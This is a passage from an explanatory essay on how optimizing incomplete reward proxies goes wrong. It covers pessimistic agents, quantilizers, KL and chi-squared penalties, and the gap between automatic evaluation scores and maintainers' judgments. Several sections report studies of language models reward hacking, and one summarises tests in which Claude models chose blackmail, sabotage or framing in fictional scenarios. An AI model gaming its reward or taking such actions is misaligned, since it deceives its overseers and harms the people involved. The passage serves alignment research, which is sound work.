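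Avoiding traps also seems to have made the agent much worse at its task. Walking straight to the goal on the 10 × 10 grid would earn a reward of about 8.2 per episode, but the agent averaged 1.23. A more demanding test would make annotators equally noisy everywhere, or have them all approve of the traps, and would also count how often the agent reaches the goal.

### Pessimism about events nobody listed

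Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different route. They put the missing bad outcomes into the hypothesis space itself. Their idealized agent has a countable set of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow its actions, and it updates a probability for each model by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

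1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It asks a mentor, such as a person, to act instead if the mentor might do considerably better, or if that worst case is 0.

In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches 0.

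The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a copy in which everything is the same until E happens and every reward after that is 0. While the agent keeps μ_E among its models, causing E has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of this copy, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

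1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Designers do not have to describe E or know that it is bad. The protection also lasts as data accumulates, at least until E happens, because μ and μ_E make identical predictions up to that point and no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. In the regression on x, by contrast, more labels shrink the only uncertainty the method has.

The guarantee requires the model class to contain the true world, which is the realizability assumption again, and μ_E for each event that matters. Cohen and Hutter ensure the second condition by including every model that a computer could run within certain time and memory limits. The agent must also be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Having the mentor act first for a period can raise the probabilities of the true world and μ_E, but their ratio stays the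 same. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is feasible only for very simple model classes.

The agent's record of actions and observations must also be able to distinguish E from other events. If the record contains only x, no event defined on it can separate an option with x = 2 and z = 3 from an ordinary option with x = 2. Options with x = 2 are common, so avoiding unprecedented events doesn't protect against the one with z = 3. The agent may also repeat any harm that has already happened once. Like the lava-avoiding robot, it avoids new events whether they are good or bad.

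### Caution that fades with learning

Other methods reduce their caution as they learn. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, study an agent that has a finite list of types its surroundings might be, and a probability for each. The agent plans against the worst outcome distribution within a certain distance of its average prediction. That distance is β times the entropy of its belief,

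H = −Σ b(z) log b(z),

where z is here a type and b(z) its probability. Entropy is highest when all types are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain of one.

Ganguly and Křetínský use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under this distance, an adversary can give probability to outcomes that the agent's prediction gives zero probability, which a KL adversary cannot do. In one test, the agent's prediction gave a catastrophe zero probability and had an expected value of 57.5. A KL adversary with a budget of 0.25 lowered the value to −3.4. A Wasserstein adversary with the same numerical budget moved 40% of the probability onto the catastrophe and lowered the value to −345.

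Someone still has to include the catastrophe in the list of possible states and set the budget. When distance is measured in units of reward, a Wasserstein budget of ε lowers the expected reward by ε. A budget of 6 would therefore lower the score in the running example from 2 to −4, but the labels provide no basis for choosing 6. Subtracting the same budget from every option's score also leaves their ranking unchanged.

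In their worked example, an agent can sprint across a bridge, for a total reward of 99 if conditions are benign and −1,001 if they are adversarial, or crawl across for a reward of 80. It crawls until it is about 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, then sprints. Raising β lowers the agent's estimates of both actions' value by the same amount, so it still switches at the same point. Ganguly and Křetínský note that β changes the switching point only when the actions face different amounts of uncertainty.

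They prove that the agent's behavior approaches the best response to the true type, provided that the type is on the list and the agent keeps making observations that distinguish the types. Suppose the bridge has a loose plank that gives way only under a sprint, and no type on the list includes it. If everything else looks benign, each observation raises the probability of the benign type and lowers the entropy, so the agent becomes less cautious and finally sprints. This reduction in caution is right for doubt about the listed types, so the method cannot detect the error when the danger is missing from the list.

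### When uncertainty does track a missing consideration

The case for pessimism is stronger than these examples suggest, because specification gaps often cause harm on unfamiliar responses. Liu and colleagues point out that optimization changes which responses occur, so a good fit to the training data does not guarantee good predictions for the new responses. When the new responses are unlike the training data, a flexible model is often uncertain about them too, so penalizing uncertainty keeps the policy away from them.

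The straight line in the running example understates this benefit. If x is normally distributed and the developer fits a cubic curve to the same 10,000 labels, the standard error of the prediction at x = 4 rises from 0.04 to about 0.24, because the data barely constrain the curve there. At x = 2, where data are plentiful, it is only about 0.03. A network that can fit many more shapes might be even more uncertain at x = 4. More flexibility would not help with the option at x = 2 and z = 3, because its x is common in the data and only its z is unusual.

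The correlation between uncertainty and missing considerations is therefore likely to hold in these cases:

- The missing consideration matters mostly at extreme values of something the model does record, and the model is flexible enough to be uncertain there.
- The model records the feature but never saw it vary, as in the earlier case where z was always 0 in training.
- Some ensemble members or annotators account for the consideration and others do not.

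Penalizing uncertain rewards is likely to fail when the harmful option looks ordinary in every recorded feature, when all the models or raters miss the same consideration, or when the model has enough data to be confident.

Reward models can also disagree about responses that are close to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three strengths of a setting meant to keep it near its reference policy. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models while checking its answers to school mathematics problems. The most conservative version gave responses closest to the ensemble's training data, yet the ensemble disagreed about them most. That version also scored highest on their measure of reward hacking, at 146 compared with 31 for the least conservative version, so disagreement was a better warning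 than distance here. The evidence is thin, though. With three conditions, chance alone would produce the predicted order one time in six. The reward hacking measure also counts only the periods when the gap between proxy and true performance was positive, and the gap was negative for most of training.

Even if uncertainty correlates strongly with error, penalizing it may not prevent harm under optimization. Suppose the search can reach 100 options whose value the model overestimates by 6, and 95 of them have high uncertainty. If an option is picked at random, a penalty that removes those 95 prevents nearly all the harm. But a search for the highest penalized score may still find one of the other five, and the penalty makes it more likely that any error the search finds has low uncertainty.

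### Testing the link on held-out errors

Developers can test whether uncertainty tracks error before relying on it. The ensemble's scores are not enough for this test, because Afrin and Shihab proved that they cannot reveal a shared error without an anchor. Developers can start by comparing disagreement with known errors, as Gleave and Irving did. The weak correlation they found is a reason not to assume that disagreement tracks error, even for errors that come from limited data.

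For a specification gap, the test needs some changes:

1. Collect selected and ordinary responses and an anchor's judgment of each, as in the earlier test for shared errors, but with the penalty switched on during the search or training.
2. Subtract the anchor's judgment from the model's score before applying the penalty. Compare the size of this error with the stated uncertainty, separately for selected and ordinary responses. In the running example, the error on ordinary options comes from u and the stated uncertainty depends only on x, so their correlation is zero. This already shows that the uncertainty does not cover z.
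3. Look at the responses with the lowest uncertainty and record the largest overestimates. If a confident, serious error affects 1% of selected responses, a developer has to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one.
4. Check the scale as well as the ranking. An uncertainty of 0.04 where the error is 6 and 0.01 where it is 0.6 gives a perfect rank correlation, but the penalty is still far too small.
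5. Plant a gap. Choose a consideration that the developer can measure, such as security, and hide it from the reward model but not from the anchor. Then see whether uncertainty rises on the responses where it matters. Repeat this with several considerations, since one may happen to vary with something the model records.

*RewardUQ* offers two measures that fit this test. One is the "confident false" rate, the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and wrong. The other checks the model's lower bound on the probability that one response beats another. It groups comparisons with similar bounds and penalizes the model when a group's average bound is higher than the share of comparisons the response won. Because this measure averages over each group, many good predictions can hide a few severe errors, so it should accompany the check of individual errors.

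Pessimism relies on uncertainty rising where a consideration is missing. Planting a gap comes closest to testing this, but it covers only considerations that somebody has thought of. If uncertainty fails to rise for several planted gaps, there is little reason to expect it to rise for an unknown one. If it does rise, a penalty is worth using, together with limits on optimization that don't depend on uncertainty estimates. If large errors remain where uncertainty is low, a stronger penalty will mostly discard good options, and the developer should look for the missing feature instead.

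## Limiting optimization without estimating the error

A penalty on uncertainty protects only where uncertainty is high. Developers can also limit how far a system departs from ordinary behavior, which doesn't require estimating where the proxy is wrong. These limits reduce performance, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how bad the results of unlimited optimization can be.

### Full optimization of an incomplete proxy

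Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, only some of which enter the proxy. A resource constraint prevents the world from having a lot of every attribute. A robot raises the proxy until it reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, the highest score that the constraint allows. They prove that this eventually pushes people's utility below any level u, however low, under three conditions:

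- Utility, the proxy and the constraint are continuous, and each strictly increases with every attribute it depends on.
- For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, where "enough" depends on u.

This is because the proxy score can still rise from the state that scores highest among those with utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources that can raise an attribute in the proxy. The robot's optimum must therefore have a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so utility has fallen below u by the time the robot gets close to that optimum.

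Suppose people value speed x and security s equally, with utility x + s, and resources require eˣ + eˢ ≤ 2. The world starts at x = s = 0, and the robot's proxy contains only x. Speed cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If security can fall to −5, utility ends at about −4.3, and if it can fall to −10, utility ends at about −9.3. If the constraint is instead x + s ≤ 0, each extra unit of speed always requires giving up one unit of security. The second condition then fails, and utility stays at 0 however much the robot increases speed.

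Moderate optimization can still help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a content recommender optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy, although the one constructed in the proof is not a natural choice. Both results are reasons to stop well short of the proxy's optimum.

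### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a way to limit optimization that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor calls a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution D, such as the actions people ordinarily take, by their proxy score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action in D.

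Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every action below it gets probability zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains.) The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost that the proxy leaves out. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

If the omitted cost averages 0.02 under the reference, its expected value under the quantilizer is at most 0.2 at q = 0.1 and at most 2 at q = 0.01. It reaches this limit only if all of the cost falls on the top-scoring actions. If the cost is unrelated to the score, its expected value stays at 0.02. Under best-of-K selection from the reference, the expected cost is similarly at most K times the average, because an action a can be selected only if at least one of the K draws produced it, which has a probability of at most K ×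 D(a).

Nobody has to know what c is, and the system does not have to record it. In the running example, a penalty on uncertainty could not separate the bad option with x = 2 and z = 3 from ordinary options with x = 2. A quantilizer would almost never pick that option, because its z is ten standard deviations above the usual level for that x, and dividing a negligible probability by 0.1 leaves it negligible. This works because the quantilizer draws whole options, each with its own z. If a developer applied the limit only to x and let a search choose the rest, the bound would not restrict z.

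The guarantee assumes that ordinary behavior respects the missing consideration on average. If the engineers who supply the reference often neglect security, the average cost might be 1 instead of 0.02, and the bound at q = 0.1 would be 10. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this assumption as a requirement that teachers properly demonstrate anything they leave out of their instructions.

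The omitted consideration must also not make actions much better than their scores. If hidden benefits can be as large as b, and the average hidden cost net of benefits is k, Carey's bound on the net cost becomes

k/q + (1 − q)b/q.

With k = 0.02, b = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 9.2 instead of 0.2. Large benefits in some ordinary actions may cancel large costs in others, and the quantilizer may keep the costly actions without the beneficial ones. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

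Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. A system that quantilizes each of three steps separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of steps 1,000 times as likely as the reference does. If harm depends on the combination of steps, the expected harm could rise from 0.02 to 20.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated walker for leaning forward, and the agent that fully optimized this proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers outperformed full optimization in all three games. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the walking game, did substantially better than imitating human play. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the agents had only samples of human play to learn from. With 380 recorded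 pinball games, the top 1% is about four games.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

RLHF's KL penalty is a softer limit. If D is the reference policy, r the learned reward and τ the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalized objective is

π(a) = D(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same proportions as in the reference. In the running example, a penalty with τ = 0.125 moves the average x to 4 but leaves z near half of x, as usual. The average true value is then 2, not the −4 of the option that an unrestrained search found. (This describes the exact optimum, which training only approximates.)

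The same formula preserves the reference's faults, because any response with nonzero probability under the reference keeps a nonzero probability under the optimal policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any policy that produces bad outputs less often than the optimal policy must score lower on the penalized objective.

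A KL limit also protects much less against rare harms than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer caps the ratio π(a)/D(a) for every action, while a KL limit caps only the average logarithm of that ratio under π. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the ratio itself under π, minus 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10 = 2.3 and a χ² of at most 9. Suppose the reference causes an accident with a harm of 20,000 once in a million responses, for an average harm of 0.02. The table gives the worst a policy could do within each limit.

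| Limit | Highest accident rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| χ² of at most 9 | 0.3% | 60 |
| KL of at most 2.3 | 20% | about 4,000 |

A policy trained with a KL penalty would approach this worst case only if the proxy gave accidents a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tails of the proxy's error. A tail is heavy if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that the reference produces a response with a proxy score above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by at least about 10 at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces scores above a million in one response out of 100,000 also raises the average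 by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If true value has light tails, its average hardly improves, because nearly all responses are still the reference's.

When the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if both tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then mostly finds middling responses with large errors.

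They tested two open reward models and found tails that looked mostly light. If a policy used the best input from their search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). But they think independence fails in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works.

### A guarantee based on correlation

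Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee that needs neither light tails nor independence. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and call them p and t. If their correlation is r, then p − rt has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(v χ²). Applying this to p − rt and rearranging gives

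E_π[t] ≥ (1/r) × (E_π[p] − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

If the right side is positive, the policy has improved the true reward. A developer can therefore check a trained policy by measuring its proxy gain and its χ² divergence, without knowing which consideration is missing. But r has to come from an anchor, and if the anchor omits the same consideration as the proxy, r will be too high and the check will be too lenient.

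In the running example, r is 0.64. If a policy shifts x upward by half a standard deviation and z follows x as usual, the bound guarantees a gain in true value of about 0.11, while the actual gain is 0.25. At a shift of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees no gain, although the actual gain is 0.5.

The divergence in this guarantee compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, while RLHF's penalty compares only the actions they choose in a given state. The two comparisons are equivalent for single chat responses, but over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a diabetes treatment simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but produced dangerous glucose levels. The table gives the median true reward from five runs of each method. Higher is better,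 and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented most of the damage. The χ² penalty also clearly improved on the reference in all three long simulations, but its advantage over KL in RLHF was small. These results are somewhat optimistic for both penalties, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that achieved the highest true reward, which a developer without a good anchor could not identify.

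### When the reference is itself a model

The reference policy is usually a model that imitates people, so a penalty for leaving it measures distance from the model, not from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters in unfamiliar situations, where a careful imitator cannot rule out every action that people would never take and so gives such actions some probability. If it gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from people.

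Their theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that gives some weight to every computable model and more weight to simpler ones. After any unprecedented event, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a limited total KL penalty. The limit depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and not on how long the policy runs afterwards. For every model of people, the imitator also includes a copy that predicts the same behavior until the event and reward-seeking behavior afterwards. No earlier data can rule out such copies. In Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this keeps the system cautious, but here it lowers the penalty for harmful behavior. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

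Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. The Mixtral base model served as both the student and the reference. When the KL divergence from the reference was limited to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's empty replies earned a neutral score. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, and staying silent after that added very little. Another language model judged the reference's transcripts better in 89% of comparisons with this teacher, and in 85% with one limited to 10 nats. These runs support the claim that a policy can amplify simple behavior with little KL divergence, but they don't support the whole theorem, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward.

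In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total KL. It is easy to overlook because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations typically compute the penalty token by token.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of people assigns. If one of those models is correct, an action that people never take gets probability zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical version yet. An ensemble of imitators could approximate one, but it would fail if all its members shared an error about what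 people would do.

### Impact penalties

An impact penalty discourages changes to the world rather than departures from a policy. One version compares the expected state of the world with what it would have been without the system. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy scores the other attributes correctly given those starting values.

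Such a penalty covers side effects that change something recorded in the system's description of the world, even if nobody said it mattered. In the restaurant example, a penalty computed from the booking database would register the deleted reservation, but one computed from the conversation with the user would not. Such penalties would also discourage beneficial changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to limit effects on a large and unknown set of attributes.

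They also consider limiting how much the robot does before people revise its proxy. This guarantees improvement if the robot does not waste resources, the steps are small, and each new proxy contains the attributes where resources currently add most to utility. People can meet the last requirement only if they know which attributes those are.

### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are less favorable to the KL penalty than Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The two results are compatible, because penalty weights are not comparable across reward scales and a stronger penalty might have worked.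 But they show that adding a KL penalty of a common size is not enough.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples. They may have done so partly because much training now uses answers that a program can check, which allow much longer optimization than learned rewards do. But checking only the final answer still leaves out how the system reached it.

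Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of parameter updates changes much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They confined updates to directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematics problems, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. The method relies on a trustworthy reference, and a delay may not be enough for a long training run.

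*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) corrects the proxy during training instead. A language model periodically reads the policy's responses and writes penalties for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and led to better final results. This method can correct a specification gap, but only if the language model detects the resulting behavior and classifies it as bad.

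Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant describes training one as an open problem. Best-of-K selection is an easy substitute when a developer can draw K samples from the reference for each decision.

### Choosing how much to restrain

A tighter limit strengthens the guarantee but gives up more of the proxy's benefits. Suppose ordinary options in the running example carry a further cost that nobody has listed. The guaranteed value in the table is the average value before this cost, minus the quantilizer's bound on the cost.

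| q | Value before hidden cost | Guaranteed value if hidden cost averages 0.02 | Guaranteed value if it averages 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | −0.67 | −8.67 |

With a hidden cost of 0.02, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee in the table, but with a cost of 0.1 it is worse than imitation. The choice depends on how well ordinary behavior respects the missing consideration, which a developer cannot learn from the proxy. A developer who can give only a range for the hidden cost might use the highest plausible figure, which is a form of maximin.

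An audit of ordinary behavior can narrow the range if the harm is common, but it will probably miss rare disasters. If the average of 0.02 comes from one disaster in a million responses, an audit of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of finding none. Where such disasters are plausible, a cap on the probability ratio is much safer than a KL penalty, though it gives up more performance.

Before training anything, developers can test a reference by drawing many responses from it, ranking them by proxy score, and having an anchor judge those near the top. If the anchor judges the top 1% to be worse than the top 10%, selecting for high scores has begun to favor something the proxy omits, and a limit that allows q = 0.01 is too loose. This test covers only situations where the reference has already acted, so developers should repeat it when the system gets new tools or a new kind of task.

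During training, the clearest sign that the reference no longer protects against the proxy's errors is that the proxy score keeps rising while the anchor's score falls. A few responses with enormous rewards may account for most of the gain, as in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case. Or the KL divergence may jump early in each conversation and then stay near zero while the responses become simpler, as with the silent teacher. If a tighter limit brings the anchor's score back up, the policy had moved too far from a sound reference. If the anchor's score stays low even when the policy is nearly identical to the reference, the reference itself is faulty and the developer needs a better one.

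## Reading an evaluation result

Developers usually run an evaluation to find out whether a limit or penalty has worked. They give the model a set of tasks, score each attempt according to a rule, and average the scores. The average is itself a proxy, so it can be imprecise or incomplete, and its error bar measures only the imprecision.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. The average score s̄ on n independent tasks then estimates the population average, with a standard error of

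SE = √(Var(s)/n), which equals √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) when every score is 0 or 1.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score. If a coding system passes 900 of 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%.

This interval is too narrow if the tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about the same passage. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

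SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summing over all i ≠ j in the same group.

If each group has m tasks whose scores have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The same factor reduces the effective number of judges in an ensemble. Suppose the 1,000 coding tasks come from 100 projects, with ten tasks each and ρ = 0.3. They then give about as much information as 270 independent tasks, and the interval widens to between 86.4% and 93.6%. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

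Comparisons between two systems can be more precise than either score, because systems tend to find the same tasks hard. If r is the correlation between their scores across tasks, the difference has a standard error of

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Suppose a new version of the coding system passes 92% of the same 1,000 tasks. If we treat the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 1.28 points, so an improvement of 2 points could easily be chance. If the two versions' scores on each task have a correlation of r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.91 points and the improvement is statistically significant. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an evaluation needs about 970 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points.

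All these formulas describe what would happen with more tasks from the same population, scored by the same rule. Miller deliberately does not judge how good particular evaluations are.

### A precise score for an incomplete target

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts in the coding evaluation pass its automatic tests, and experienced reviewers then read those 900 solutions. The reviewers apply criteria that the tests don't cover, such as security and readability, and correctly reject a third of the solutions. Only 600 of the 1,000 attempts, or 60%, are acceptable.

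| Tasks | Pass rate | 95% interval | Acceptable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 86.3% to 93.7% | 60% | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88.1% to 91.9% | 60% | 30 points |
| 4,000 | 90% | 89.1% to 90.9% | 60% | 30 points |

Running four times as many tasks would halve the interval's width but leave the gap at 30 points. A developer would learn much more by having reviewers read 100 of the passing solutions. If they rejected 33, the estimated share of acceptable attempts would be about 60%, with a wide interval, from 52% to 69%, that still lies far below the automatic score. If the reviewers read all 900, the paired method would also give an interval for the gap. The two verdicts differ on 300 tasks and agree on 700, so the gap has a standard error of 1.45 points and an interval from 27 to 33 points.

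Researchers who build tests call this second property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. One component, content validity, is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured, so a specification gap in an evaluation is a failure of content validity. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

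Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks (published evaluations for comparing models) from major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but this could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition. Alignment benchmarks often have this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness". Their developers can't say what a score omits until they decide what the word should cover.

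### Automatic tests and maintainers' reviews

Open-source software allows a direct comparison between a score and a fuller judgment. Automatic tests can check a proposed code change, called a pull request, and a maintainer can review it and decide whether to merge it. METR, which evaluates AI models, has made this comparison twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality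 that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed.

Apart from faults in core functionality, these problems were about as common in pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed, so passing was little evidence that a pull request was free of them. But four passing pull requests is a very small sample. If half of all passing pull requests were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

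METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of those issues, without telling them who or what had written each one. Averaged over five models, the rate at which maintainers would merge the work was 34.9 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.2.

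The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by this baseline, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points with a standard error of 2.7. That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 changes. The two published gaps imply that, before adjustment, the automatic tests passed about 58% of the models' changes on average and the maintainers accepted about 23%. If the true baseline were at either end of its 95% interval, about 55% or 81%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 or 30 points. The gap is clearly real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

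METR also checked whether the automatic tests had rejected valid solutions. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one issue.

What to fix depends on why maintainers rejected the changes. They rejected some for poor code quality, which the benchmark never scored. They rejected others for failing to solve the issue or breaking other code, which the tests were supposed to catch. Better tests for each issue would help with broken code but do little for code quality, and adding more issues to the benchmark would help with neither.

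The gap also seemed to widen over time, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The main problem here is lack of data, so a larger study of the same kind would help.

Neither study shows that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

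### Training on cases like the test

An informative test can become uninformative because of how developers train against it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

Training the model on responses that showed good behavior in thousands of similar, generated scenarios reduced the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1%. However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misaligned behavior in separate automated audits.

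A different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall result for misaligned behavior on the separate assessment. Only that assessment distinguished the two training methods. Running the original test 10,000 times would have given a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points on the 1% figure, but it would not have shown which model was better aligned.

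Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test distribution makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They add that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anyone reading a score therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar cases. The separate, older automated assessment also has limits.

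### Averages that hide inconsistency

An evaluation result can leave out consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

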